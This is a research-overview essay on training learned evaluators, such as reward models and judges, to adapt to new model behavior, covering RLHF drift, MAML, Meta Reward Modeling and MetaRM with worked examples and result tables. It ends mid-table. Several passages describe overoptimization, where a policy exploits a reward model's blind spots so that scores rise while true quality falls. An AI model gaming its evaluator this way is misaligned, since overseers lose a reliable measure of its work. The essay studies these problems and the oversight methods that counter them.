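# Can Learned Evaluators Be Trained to Adapt Quickly to Behavior They Have Not Yet Seen?

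## What a learned evaluator is and why it goes out of date

A learned evaluator is a model trained to score or compare the outputs of another model. Language model developers use learned evaluators because a program can't check much of what they want with a formula, such as a helpful answer, a faithful summary or an appropriate refusal, and because people can't read everything a model writes during training. An evaluator is trained on a sample of human judgments and can then cheaply evaluate any number of new outputs.

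A learned evaluator is trained on examples from existing models, but it must judge later models, which may write quite differently. Developers can collect new human judgments and retrain the evaluator each time. It is an open question whether they could instead prepare an evaluator in advance to adjust to unfamiliar behavior with few or no new judgments.

Most learned evaluators are either reward models or judges. A reward model gives each output a single score, usually to guide training. A judge is a language model that compares outputs and picks the better one, often with reasons. Researchers call the model being evaluated the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

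### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the loop that joins policy and evaluator. The researchers trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games. These policies needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far too much for a person to grade, so the researchers ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acted and learned from the rewards that a reward model predicted. In the second, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the one they preferred. The third kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

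*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to a broad range of written instructions. People first wrote example answers, and a language model learned to imitate them. Labelers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to those rankings. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers can repeat the ranking and training steps with new comparisons of answers from the current best language model, but in practice most of the comparisons came from earlier versions that had only learned by imitation.

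The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the final step as often taking thousands or millions of batches, with the policy adjusted between them. The method is appealing because no person has to look at any of those answers, but this is also a weakness.

### How comparisons become scores

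The raw material is the preference pair: two outputs for the same prompt, with a label saying which is better. Comparisons are easier for people to give consistently than grades on a scale, but the training algorithm needs a number for each output. Most reward models bridge the gap with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden strength and that the chance of one output winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and the strengths are exp(r(A)) and exp(r(B)), then

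P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a prompt asks why there are two high tides a day, and the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.5 and answer B a score of 1.5. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a person would prefer A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would give the same result, because only the gap enters the formula. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one will beat the other.

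To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. For one pair it is

loss = −log P(the output people chose)

If the labeler picked A, the loss on the tides pair is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeler picked B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores harder in the opposite direction. Over many thousands of pairs, these small pushes produce a model that ranks outputs roughly as the labelers would. But the total loss includes only the labeled pairs, so the score the model gives to an output unlike any in its data is a by-product of fitting those pairs. Because a score is meaningful only relative to other scores, a high score doesn't show whether the training data support it.

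A judge can skip this fitting. Lambert reproduces a typical judge prompt, which asks a language model to compare two answers to a user's question, ignore their order and length, explain itself briefly and then give a verdict. Some developers train models specially for the role. Some designs fall in between. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Meta improves the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes one reward model that scores each response separately and a companion model that takes both responses and predicts the winner directly. The team uses the separate scores to guide training, but consults both models when choosing which version of the chat model to release, so that a flaw in one evaluator is less likely to determine the choice.

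### Why the loop undermines itself

In the basic version of the loop, every labeled pair comes from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning began. Training then changes the policy, and the better it works, the less the policy's outputs resemble the ones people compared.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turn this into a short argument. Call the starting policy π₁ and some later version πᵢ. Let θ° be the reward-model settings with the lowest possible loss on pairs from π₁, given unlimited labels, and let θ* be the settings with the lowest possible loss on pairs from πᵢ. By definition,

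loss on πᵢ's pairs with θ° ≥ loss on πᵢ's pairs with θ*

and the two sides are typically equal only at the first training step, when πᵢ still is π₁. After that the policy learns from a reward model tuned to somebody else's writing, so to speak. Even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy and unlimited training may fail to produce the best policy.

Even unlimited labels would not cure the problem if, as the argument assumes, no reward model can reproduce human judgment exactly. Fitting the model then gives up accuracy on outputs that are rare in the data to gain accuracy on common ones, and a later policy may produce the rare ones constantly. A real, finite dataset makes the problem worse, because an output that the starting policy almost never produces will probably not appear in any pair.

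Drift can damage an evaluator in more than one way. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that scores become miscalibrated, meaning that a gap of 1 no longer corresponds to 73% agreement, or easier to exploit. *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes instead that the reward model stops telling the policy's answers apart. The score gaps shrink, the predicted preferences move toward 50%, and the policy has little to learn from. Because training favors whatever scores well, drift can also carry the policy toward answers the evaluator overrates. This is how overoptimization begins, with scores rising while true quality falls.

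Developers do have a brake. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, give the usual form, in which the policy receives

total reward = r(x, y) − η × KL(current policy, starting policy)

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the current policy's probabilities have moved from the starting policy's. The constant η sets how strongly the penalty discourages this movement. The penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model is accurate, but a strong penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones, because improving the policy also moves it. The penalty does not help when a developer applies an evaluator built for one generation of models to the next, which has a different starting policy.

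### New behavior and new standards

An evaluator can go out of date because the policy produces new behavior while the standard for good output stays the same, or because the standard itself changes. Treating these two causes as one leads to much confusion.

A teacher who has marked history essays for twenty years faces new behavior when pupils start handing in essays full of confident footnotes, some of them to books that do not exist. What makes a good history essay has not changed, but the teacher learned to treat footnotes as a sign of diligence, and that shortcut now misleads. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives an example of a new standard, in which a hospital revises its treatment protocols and the right answer for the same patients with the same symptoms changes.

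Probability notation makes the split exact. Write x for a prompt, y for an output (or a pair of outputs) and ℓ for the label that a competent person would give. The chance of meeting all three together factors into

p(x, y, ℓ) = p(x) × p(y | x) × p(ℓ | x, y)

where the bar means "given". The middle factor is the policy's behavior and the last is the standard. Under new behavior p(y | x) changes and p(ℓ | x, y) does not. Under a new standard p(ℓ | x, y) changes, even if the outputs stay exactly as they were. In the general literature, as Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, set it out, a change in the inputs alone is a covariate shift and a change in the labels given the same inputs is a concept shift. For an evaluator, the policy's outputs are inputs, so new behavior is a covariate shift, and Ackermann and colleagues classify the drift inside the training loop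 that way.

When the policy's behavior changes, the old labels are all still correct, but they cover outputs that the policy now rarely writes. An evaluator might therefore make some progress by using its old labels better. A change in the standard, however, makes some of those labels wrong. If only the standard changes, the outputs stay the same, so no amount of unlabeled output can reveal the change, and someone has to provide new information about what people want.

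Most experiments on adaptable evaluators test new standards: a new user with different tastes, a new task, a new language. An evaluator overseeing a model that keeps changing has to cope with new behavior. Success at one is only indirect evidence about the other. Standards and behavior can also change together, as when a chatbot launches in a new country and both its users' expectations and its answers change. According to the healthcare framework, a remedy designed for only one of these shifts cannot handle both at once.

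### What the evaluator receives from the new situation

Methods for handling a shift differ mainly in what information they use about the new situation. Suppose a company has built an evaluator from the outputs of five past models, and a sixth model is about to arrive.

Domain generalization uses nothing from the sixth model, so the evaluator has to be ready beforehand. A domain is a body of data from one source, here the labeled outputs of one model. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) defines the aim as the lowest possible error on a test domain that is unavailable during training, given several different training domains. The standard example, from image recognition, is to train a classifier on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then use it to classify sketches.

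Unlabeled adaptation uses outputs from the sixth model but no verdicts on them. Some methods use these outputs while training the evaluator, and others adjust a finished evaluator as it works, which Xiao and Snoek call test-time adaptation. They say the large majority of test-time methods address covariate shift, which is consistent with the point that outputs alone don't show the standards for judging them.

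Few-shot adaptation uses a few human-labeled examples, say a few dozen preference pairs from the sixth model. In a refresh, the most extensive option, developers collect a new batch of labels on the current policy's outputs and either retrain the evaluator or train it further.

Meta-learning does not belong on this scale, because it is a way of training and not an amount of data. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, describe its aim as improving the learning algorithm itself over many episodes of learning. The common recipe, which Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2024), in *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning*, lay out, divides the data into training tasks and splits each task in two: a support set to learn from and a query set to test on. In the company's case each of the five past models could be a training task. The evaluator adapts to a few labeled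 pairs from one model, takes a test on other pairs from the same model, and the training procedure then alters the evaluator's starting point so that the test would have gone better. Over all the tasks, it looks for the starting point θ that minimizes

the average over tasks i of: loss on query set i, after adapting θ to support set i

The ordinary loss measures how accurate an evaluator is already, while this one measures how accurate it is after a little further training. The same method can be used for domain generalization by holding out one past model at a time and testing the evaluator on it without further training. In the standard setup, all tasks, including the future one, come from a single distribution. That can be a fair description of image collections, but we can only assume it holds for a sixth model that nobody has built yet.

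### The question and four answers to it

Suppose an evaluator has learned from labeled outputs of past policies. Then a new policy appears, or the current one changes during training, and its outputs look different although the standard for good output stays the same. The question is whether the evaluator can be trained in advance to judge the new outputs accurately when it has seen none of them, only unlabeled examples, or a few labeled ones. It should be compared with an ordinary evaluator given the same data, since a few new labels may help any evaluator a little.

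"A handful" and "quickly" are relative to what full training requires. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes more than a million human comparisons, collected in weekly batches. Ackermann and colleagues call it computationally infeasible to retrain the reward model after every policy update, and Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, also rule out full retraining at each iteration as too resource-intensive. Quick adaptation therefore has to use few enough resources to be repeated within a training run, or at least finish before the next policy replaces the one it was meant for.

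Researchers and developers lean toward four different answers:

- Adapting from a few labels is a skill that an evaluator can acquire in advance, by practicing on many earlier tasks.
- An evaluator can adapt with no new labels, because the policy's own outputs or internal states, together with the old labels, hold enough information; Dou and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both build methods on this idea.
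- Special training for adaptability is unnecessary, because a large model with broad pretraining (its initial training on huge amounts of text) can already judge unfamiliar outputs from instructions and perhaps a few examples.
- Each new model needs fresh human labels, the position of *Llama 2*, whose developers collected new preferences on the latest version before each round of tuning, and close to the practice of Nie and colleagues, who fold data from each newly deployed model into the next cycle of reward-model training.

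## The view that adapting from a few labels can be learned in advance

Labels are scarcest just after something has changed, which is when an evaluator most needs them. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for users with different tastes. A developer could fit a separate reward model to each user, but with only a few comparisons per user, the model would mostly learn the quirks of those comparisons. Pooling every user's comparisons gives plenty of data, but the labels contradict each other and the resulting model suits nobody in particular. Cai and colleagues conclude that a reward model should learn how to adapt to a user instead of learning any one set of preferences.

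Learning in advance how to adapt from a few labels can work only if tasks have something in common. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, argue that they usually do, because in robotics the reward for one task is mostly a combination of pieces of the rewards for others. Comparisons about opening windows and drawers should therefore help a reward model learn about opening doors. A model trained on many such tasks has already learned what they share, so it needs only a few labels to learn what is particular to the new task.

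The same argument applies to an evaluator of changing models. Suppose each of the company's five past models misled evaluators in a different way, such as with padding or a confident tone. Labels on each model's outputs would show which surface features had stopped tracking quality. At best, an evaluator that had practiced correcting for such features on five models might need only a few dozen labels to do it for the sixth.

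### Learning a starting point

The best-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017. It works with any model that learns by gradient descent, the standard procedure of repeatedly nudging a model's settings in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. MAML leaves this procedure as it is and looks for a set of starting values from which a few nudges go a long way. (Other methods leave the settings alone and put the labeled examples in the model's input.)

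Training repeats four steps, which Cai and colleagues lay out for tasks in general:

1. The training program picks a few tasks, say two users, and makes a copy of the current starting settings θ for each.
2. It adapts each copy to its task's support set, with one or a few inner steps.
3. It measures the loss of each adapted copy on the task's query set.
4. It takes one outer step, which changes θ so that the query losses would have been lower.

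In symbols, the inner step for task i is

θᵢ = θ − α × (gradient of the loss on support set i, at θ)

and the outer step is

θ ← θ − β × (gradient with respect to θ of the summed query losses, each measured at θᵢ)

where α and β are step sizes. The program then discards the adapted copies and picks new tasks. When a developer later meets a new task, only the inner step remains: start from θ, adapt to the few labels available, and use the result.

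The outer step is unusual because it measures the loss at the adapted settings but changes the starting ones, θ. Training must therefore also calculate how a small change in θ would have altered the inner step. Since only the loss after adapting counts, MAML can end up with starting settings that are worse on average before adapting, if one step from them gives a lower loss.

### One label, worked through

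Cai and colleagues apply this to reward models in a method they call Meta Reward Modeling. They keep the inner step small by giving each user a few weights to adapt and leaving the rest of the model alone. With two base reward functions, φ₁ and φ₂, which all users share, the score for user i is

r(x, y) = w₁ × φ₁(x, y) + w₂ × φ₂(x, y)

and only w₁ and w₂ belong to the user. The base functions come out of training without names, but suppose that φ₁ happens to track directness and φ₂ thoroughness. Every user starts from weights of (0.5, 0.5). A new user sees a short and a long answer to the question about the tides and prefers the short one. The short answer scores 1 point higher than the long one on φ₁ and 2 points lower on φ₂, so the base score gaps are (1, −2). Before adapting, the model predicts

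score gap = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5

P(user prefers the short answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)) ≈ 38%

So it expected the other choice. For the Bradley–Terry loss the inner step has a simple form: each weight moves by the step size, times one minus the predicted probability, times that function's gap. With a step size of 0.5,

w₁ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.62 × 1 ≈ 0.81

w₂ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.62 × (−2) ≈ −0.12

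The score gap becomes 0.81 × 1 + (−0.12) × (−2), or about 1.06, and the predicted preference rises to 74%.

One label has reversed the prediction, and because the weights apply to every answer, it also changes how the model scores everything else for this user. This is an efficient use of the label, but a single comparison is weak evidence for such a broad change. The weight on thoroughness is now negative, so the model scores answers lower for being thorough.

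The query set reveals this kind of mistake. Suppose it contains a pair in which the same user preferred an answer that was 1 point more direct and 2 points more thorough. The starting weights give that choice a probability of 82%, but the adapted weights give it only 64%. The outer step therefore changes the starting weights, to about (0.55, 0.55) with an outer step size of 0.1. Adapting from there on the same single label gives 67% on the query pair and still 74% on the first pair. In real training, the program sums this correction over several users and also adjusts the base functions, φ₁ and φ₂, so that they come to capture how users tend to differ.

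### How much the practice gains

Cai and colleagues tested the method on two collections of human preferences. PRISM holds conversations with language models in which participants marked the responses they preferred, and 1,287 of its users had enough data, with about six conversations each. Reddit TLDR holds comparisons of summaries by 40 annotators. The researchers meta-trained on half of the users and then adapted to the other half, using half of each new user's PRISM data or 50 TLDR pairs. They averaged over 20 random splits. For the unseen users, the percentage of held-out pairs that each method ranked correctly was:

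| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR, 100 pairs per training user | Reddit TLDR, 150 pairs per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everybody | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Best earlier personalized method | 64.5 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older embeddings | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

The last row overstates the method's advantage. Most of these systems start from embeddings, lists of numbers that a pretrained reward model, Skywork-Reward, computes for each answer. Most of the baselines use its first version, while the best figures for Meta Reward Modeling use the second, which is more accurate even without personalization (64.5% against 62.6% on TLDR). When both use the first version's embeddings, Meta Reward Modeling beats a model without personalization by 0.7 percentage points on PRISM and by 1.2 or 1.3 on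 TLDR.

When Cai and colleagues removed the meta-learning and fitted each user's weights separately, accuracy on unseen PRISM users fell to 63.1%, below the 64.2% of the model that ignores who the user is. This supports the idea that adapting to a few labels is a skill that takes practice, but it also means that more than half of the 1.8 points meta-learning added only made up for the accuracy lost by adapting without it.

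The average also hides the users for whom adaptation failed. To help them, Cai and colleagues give extra weight in the outer step to users whose query loss stays high after adaptation. Even so, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of unseen PRISM users was 37.9%, compared with 36.1% without meta-learning and 50% for guessing. Chance probably explains some of this, since each user has only a few test conversations and the worst tenth is selected for its low scores. But a developer who adapts an evaluator to one new model needs to know whether that adaptation worked, and an average over many users doesn't show this.

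Earlier work in robotics had reduced the number of labels needed by much more. Hejna and Sadigh used MAML to train reward models on comparisons between short stretches of simulated robot behavior, drawn from ten tasks in Meta-World, a benchmark of manipulation skills. They tested the models on six other tasks, with a program standing in for the human labeler. PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns each task from scratch, had needed up to 50,000 comparisons. Robots trained with the meta-trained reward models reached nearly 100% success on almost all of the six tasks with a twentieth of PEBBLE's comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh then trained robots on real people's answers, including on a window-closing task that PEBBLE could not learn from such answers.

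The test tasks closely resembled the training tasks. All of them came from one benchmark and shared the same space of states and actions. The test skills included closing a door and opening a drawer. In the experiments on a physical arm, the new tasks differed from the old ones only in where the arm or the block had to go. Hejna and Sadigh expect that for a task far outside the training set, training a reward model from scratch would work better than adapting one. They saw a mild case of this on the door-closing task with human labelers. Training on the earlier tasks had led the reward model to favor grasping the handle, although the robot could have closed the door more simply by slamming its arm into it.

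The twentyfold figure also combines the effect of meta-learning with the effect of extra data, because PEBBLE had no data from other tasks, and it leaves out the labels used on MAML's ten practice tasks. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on the same ten tasks without meta-learning. Hejna and Sadigh instead compared two ways of using the meta-trained model. In one, they kept updating it as new labels arrived. In the other, which worked better, they restarted from the meta-trained model each time and adapted it to all the labels collected so far.

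This second comparison bears on new behavior because a robot's behavior changes a great deal while it learns. For instance, nobody can compare two ways of placing a block until the robot can pick one up. A good starting point helped the reward model adapt as the policy changed and reduced the labeling needed for each update, but the model still received fresh labels on the current policy's behavior throughout.

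Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, include the rival that the robot study lacks. They treat each language as a task. A reward model practices on four Romance languages, with 16,000 preference pairs from each, and then adapts to another language with 100 pairs. Their multitask baseline uses the same multilingual data with the inner step size set to zero, which turns MAML back into ordinary joint training. The plain baseline uses only the 100 pairs. In each case a small policy then trained on the reward model's scores, and a separate, fixed reward model judged how often its answers beat those of the untrained policy. The win rates in percent were:

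| New language | Meta-trained | Multitask | 100 pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 66.2 | 64.6 | 49.1 |
| Catalan | 63.3 | 63.0 | 50.0 |
| Romanian | 85.2 | 63.4 | 60.3 |
| Arabic | 76.9 | 59.3 | 50.7 |
| Slovak | 77.3 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| Indonesian | 82.1 | 44.2 | 48.7 |

The abstract's gain of up to 33.4 points matches the difference between meta-training and the plain baseline in Indonesian. The gain over multitask training is below 2 points in French, Catalan and Slovak and between 17 and 38 points in the other languages. Distance from the Romance family doesn't explain this pattern, since the gain is large in Romanian and small in Slovak. The advantage can also fade with more labels. Multitask training did better with 12,000 or 40,000 French pairs, although meta-training kept its lead in Catalan and Romanian.

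Lin and colleagues also meta-trained the stage in which the policy learns by imitation, so these win rates don't measure the evaluator alone. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is more direct evidence, and it was consistently higher than the plain baseline's as the model adapted to Arabic, Slovak and Indonesian. In Slovak, however, the policy trained with the more accurate reward model was barely better. The method took little compute. For a 7-billion-parameter model, meta-training the reward model took 10 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 8 for multitask training, and adapting it to a new language took 15 minutes. Lin and colleagues reduced the computation with a common shortcut that ignores part of the inner step's effect when computing the outer step.

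They also prove a guarantee for a simplified reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. After enough training, the expected distance between the start that MAML finds and the ideal start is at most

2ασ / m

where α is the inner step size, σ measures how far the tasks pull the model in different directions, and m measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. The more alike the tasks are, the tighter the guarantee. The proof keeps the standard assumption that all tasks come from a single distribution, so it has no bearing on a task from anywhere else.

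### Testing a reward model by the policy it trains

A reward model can predict labels well and still teach a policy badly. Jia (2024), in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, therefore puts the training of a policy inside the meta-learning loop. Each task is a text domain, such as one category of product reviews. At the inner level, a policy learns from ordinary text in that domain and gives more weight to whatever the reward model scores highly:

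inner loss = −log π(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to output y, and β controls how much the scores matter. The outer level takes a labeled pair from the same domain and checks whether the policy now favors the output that people preferred:

outer loss = −log [ π(preferred | x) / (π(preferred | x) + π(rejected | x)) ]

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the policy's own probabilities as the two strengths. The outer step traces the error back through 50 to 200 inner steps and changes the reward model so that the next policy trained with it would rank the pair better.

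For each new domain, Jia freezes the reward model and trains a new policy on ordinary text from that domain, without any preference labels from it. Only the policy adapts, so the reward model relies on domain generalization, which Jia achieves through meta-learning.

Jia tested the method with an 11-billion-parameter language model on four domains of Amazon reviews, where the task was to finish a review positively, and on 18 domains of Reddit questions. The policies ranked 86% of the labeled pairs correctly in held-out review domains and 75% in held-out Reddit domains. These figures measure the trained policies, not the reward model's own scores. When GPT-4 compared the policies' Reddit answers with the answers people had preferred, it chose the policy's answer about 67% of the time on average, compared with about 60% for a standard pipeline and 55% for imitation alone. In the standard pipeline,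 a reward model trained jointly on the same preference data guided a policy on the same held-out text.

The comparison is fair and the gain is solid. The outer test also suits oversight better than label prediction does, because it penalizes a reward model that trains a policy badly. But the inner level only reweights existing text. During this step, the policy doesn't generate its own answers to be scored, so the reward model isn't trained against the odd, high-scoring outputs that a policy finds in reinforcement learning.

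### What the training tasks vary

Whether any of this prepares an evaluator for new behavior depends on what changed between practice and test. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) came closest to studying a changing policy in *Divergent Paths*. They built a few-shot evaluator for AI agents and tested it on agents whose behavior it had never seen.

| Study | One training task | New at test | Labels from the new situation | What shifts |
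|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hejna and Sadigh | A robot skill | Other skills on the same benchmark | A twentieth of PEBBLE's comparisons | The standard, while the policy also changes as it learns |
| Jia | A text domain | Other domains | None | Mainly the prompts and their subject matter |
| Cai and colleagues | A user | Other users | Half of about six conversations, or 50 pairs | The standard |
| Lin and colleagues | A language | Another language | 100 pairs | The prompts and outputs, and perhaps the standard |
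| Gill and colleagues | A job for an agent | Other jobs, done by another agent | Usually four successes and four failures per job | The standard and the policy |

Most of these studies vary the standard or the subject matter. Cai and colleagues state that their method assumes a user's preferences don't change during adaptation, and they measure accuracy on fixed pairs without training a policy. Their unseen users judge answers from the same collection as the other users. MetaRM, which Wang and colleagues also describe, uses meta-learning to adapt to a policy that changes during training, but does so without new labels.

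Gill and colleagues' evaluator, Precog-RM, predicts whether an agent's attempt at a job will succeed. It doesn't use MAML. A small network turns the record of an attempt, meaning the agent's actions and what came back from its environment, into a point in space. For a new job, the evaluator averages the points of a few successful attempts and does the same for a few failures. It then scores any further attempt by its distance from the two averages:

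P(success) = exp(−d₁) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂))

where d₁ is the distance to the average success and d₂ the distance to the average failure. An attempt at distance 1 from the successes and 2 from the failures gets 73%. The meta-learning lies in training the network, over 10,000 practice rounds, to place attempts so that this simple rule works on jobs it hasn't seen.

The researchers collected attempts by three models of different ability, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5-mini, on benchmarks of customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. They measured accuracy as the chance that the evaluator ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The network averaged 0.795 when it practiced on one model and judged another. It reached 0.835 on the third model after practicing on the other two, and about 0.86 on models it had practiced on. Part of this accuracy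 comes from the labeled attempts rather than the practice. In a smaller test on the customer-service tasks, a network with random settings scored 0.830 on new models, compared with 0.886 for a trained network given the same labeled attempts.

The evaluator was better prepared for an unfamiliar model when it had practiced on more models, which is encouraging for the view. Gill and colleagues attribute the gain from a second practice model entirely to the variety of models, because all three models attempted the same jobs. This overstates the case a little, because they dropped jobs on which a model nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, which left 36 function-calling jobs for GPT-5-mini and 93 for DeepSeek. A second model could therefore bring in additional jobs as well as different behavior.

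Among the three results with two practice models, the evaluator scored lowest, 0.801, when it practiced on the two weaker models and was tested on DeepSeek, the strongest. Oversight similarly requires evaluators trained on older, weaker models to judge newer, stronger ones. However, three models are too few to establish a trend, and the results with a single practice model don't show one. The evaluator also failed to carry over to new kinds of work. On a benchmark absent from its practice, it did no better than an untrained network, and sometimes worse.

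The three models come from different families, so moving between them doesn't test whether an evaluator can judge one policy accurately as it trains. A direct test would have the evaluator practice on early checkpoints (saved versions of a policy during training) and then judge later ones. Gill and colleagues came closer to this when they used Precog-RM while training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on customer-service tasks with reinforcement learning. Whenever the evaluator was confident enough of an outcome, it ended the attempt early and its prediction served as the reward. Ordinary training raised the model's success rate from 20.8% to 35.0%. Training with a cautious evaluator raised it to 35.6% and used 10% less computation. A less cautious setting used 47% less computation and reached 31.9%, and the least cautious used 63% less and reached 28.3%.

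Qwen3-8B was new to the evaluator, and its behavior changed as it learned. But the cautious version drew its labeled examples from finished attempts in the same run, which the benchmark's checker had marked as successes or failures. It also let at least a quarter of the attempts at each job finish and receive their true reward. The 47% version used examples collected beforehand from a different model, and it kept about 78% of the improvement from ordinary training. Final success rates alone cannot show whether its predictions were as accurate in the last of the 50 batches as in the first.

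## The view that an evaluator can adapt without new labels

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, whereas a developer can easily sample thousands of outputs whenever the policy changes, and reinforcement learning produces them anyway. This is one reason to adapt an evaluator without new labels. The stronger reason is that every old label stays correct when the policy's behavior changes, so the evaluator already has evidence about the standard and lacks only information about the new outputs it must judge.

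The history teacher could do something similar without anyone marking a new essay. After noticing all the footnotes in the new essays, the teacher could search twenty years of marked essays for ones in which the number of footnotes didn't match the quality of the history. This only works if the old essays include some of that kind, and much of the argument about this view is over whether they do.

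### Reweighting the old labels

The most direct version keeps the old labels and changes how much each one counts. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the old pairs, but weight each pair by how much likelier the current policy is to write its two answers, A and B, than the starting policy was:

weight = [πᵢ(A | x) × πᵢ(B | x)] / [π₁(A | x) × π₁(B | x)]

The full ratio also contains the probability that a person prefers A to B, in both the numerator and the denominator. These terms cancel because people still judge by the same standard. With unlimited old pairs, minimizing the weighted loss gives the reward model that best suits the current policy, without new labels or samples.

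Real datasets are limited and the weights vary enormously, so a few pairs could dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million to one into a weight of about 1.01. This leaves almost no correction, but the method still helped. On Reddit summaries, with a larger reward model used in place of human judges, a small policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% after three stages, each with its own reward model.

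Much of that gain probably comes from another part of the method, which măsures the KL penalty at each new stage from the latest policy instead of the original one. This gives the policy more room to move. In a separate set of single runs, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% with the original reward model. Two stages with reweighting reached 68.6%, and three reached 71.7%. Reweighting also cannot help where the old pairs contain nothing like the new outputs.

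### MetaRM, step by step

MetaRM, the method of Dou and colleagues, puts the new outputs themselves into the training of the reward model. A later version, *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes the same method. To measure how far the reward model's scores have bunched together, the researchers sample k answers to one prompt and compute

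J = (2/k²) × the sum over all pairs of answers of σ(|score gap|)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). With five answers, J is 0.4 when all the scores are equal and approaches 0.8 as the gaps grow. Each update of the reward model then has four steps:

1. Take a batch of answers that the current policy has written, without labels.
2. Move the reward model's settings θ a small way in the direction that widens the score gaps: θ′ = θ + η × ∇J(θ), where ∇ stands for the gradient and η is a step size.
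3. Compute the ordinary preference loss L on a batch of old labeled pairs, using the moved settings θ′.
4. Apply the gradient of that loss to the original settings: θ ← θ − α × ∇L(θ′).

The method then discards θ′, much as MAML discards its adapted copies. Unlike MAML, which uses labels from the new task in its temporary step, this method takes that step without labels and uses the old labels only afterwards, to correct it.

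A first-order expansion shows what the procedure rewards. For a small step,

L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) + (θ′ − θ) · ∇L(θ) = L(θ) + η × ∇J(θ) · ∇L(θ)

So MetaRM roughly minimizes the old preference loss plus a dot product, which is positive when two directions agree and negative when they oppose each other. ∇J points toward wider gaps and ∇L points toward a higher preference loss. The added term is therefore lowest when widening the gaps also lowers the preference loss. (The match is rough because step 4 ignores how θ′ itself depends on θ, the same kind of shortcut that Lin and colleagues took.)

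Lowering the loss means moving against ∇L, so the dot product is smaller when widening the gaps and lowering the loss call for similar changes. Dou and colleagues write that it is greater in this case, and that the model then learns more from the pairs concerned. The method still favors agreement between the two goals, because it minimizes the term. But the explanation misidentifies which old pairs have the most influence, and that matters for the main objection to the method.

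### Wider gaps and correct gaps

J depends only on the size of each gap. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same J as scores of 1 and 3, so a wide gap is no evidence that the better answer has the higher score. Worse, the widening step pushes each pair of scores further apart in their existing order. If the reward model has ranked two new answers wrongly, the direct effect of step 2 is to increase the worse answer's lead.

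Defenders of MetaRM can reply that the old labels control the direction of training, since only step 4 makes a lasting change and it uses only correct human judgments. A small example supports this argument. Suppose a reward model scores essays on footnotes and soundness, with a weight of 0.5 on each. The policy writes two essays, and the worse one has 3 more units of footnotes and 1 unit less soundness. The reward model mistakenly scores the worse essay 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point higher. With η = 1, the widening step moves the weights to about 0.79 and 0.40, which roughly doubles this gap.

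Now suppose there are two old labeled pairs. In pair A, people preferred an essay with 1 more unit of both features. In pair B, they preferred one with 1 unit fewer footnotes and 2 units more soundness. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, each pair pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong verdict:

| | Pull at the original weights | Pull after the widening step |
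|---|---|---|
| Pair A (footnotes and soundness agree) | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Pair B (footnotes and soundness conflict) | 0.38 | 0.50 |

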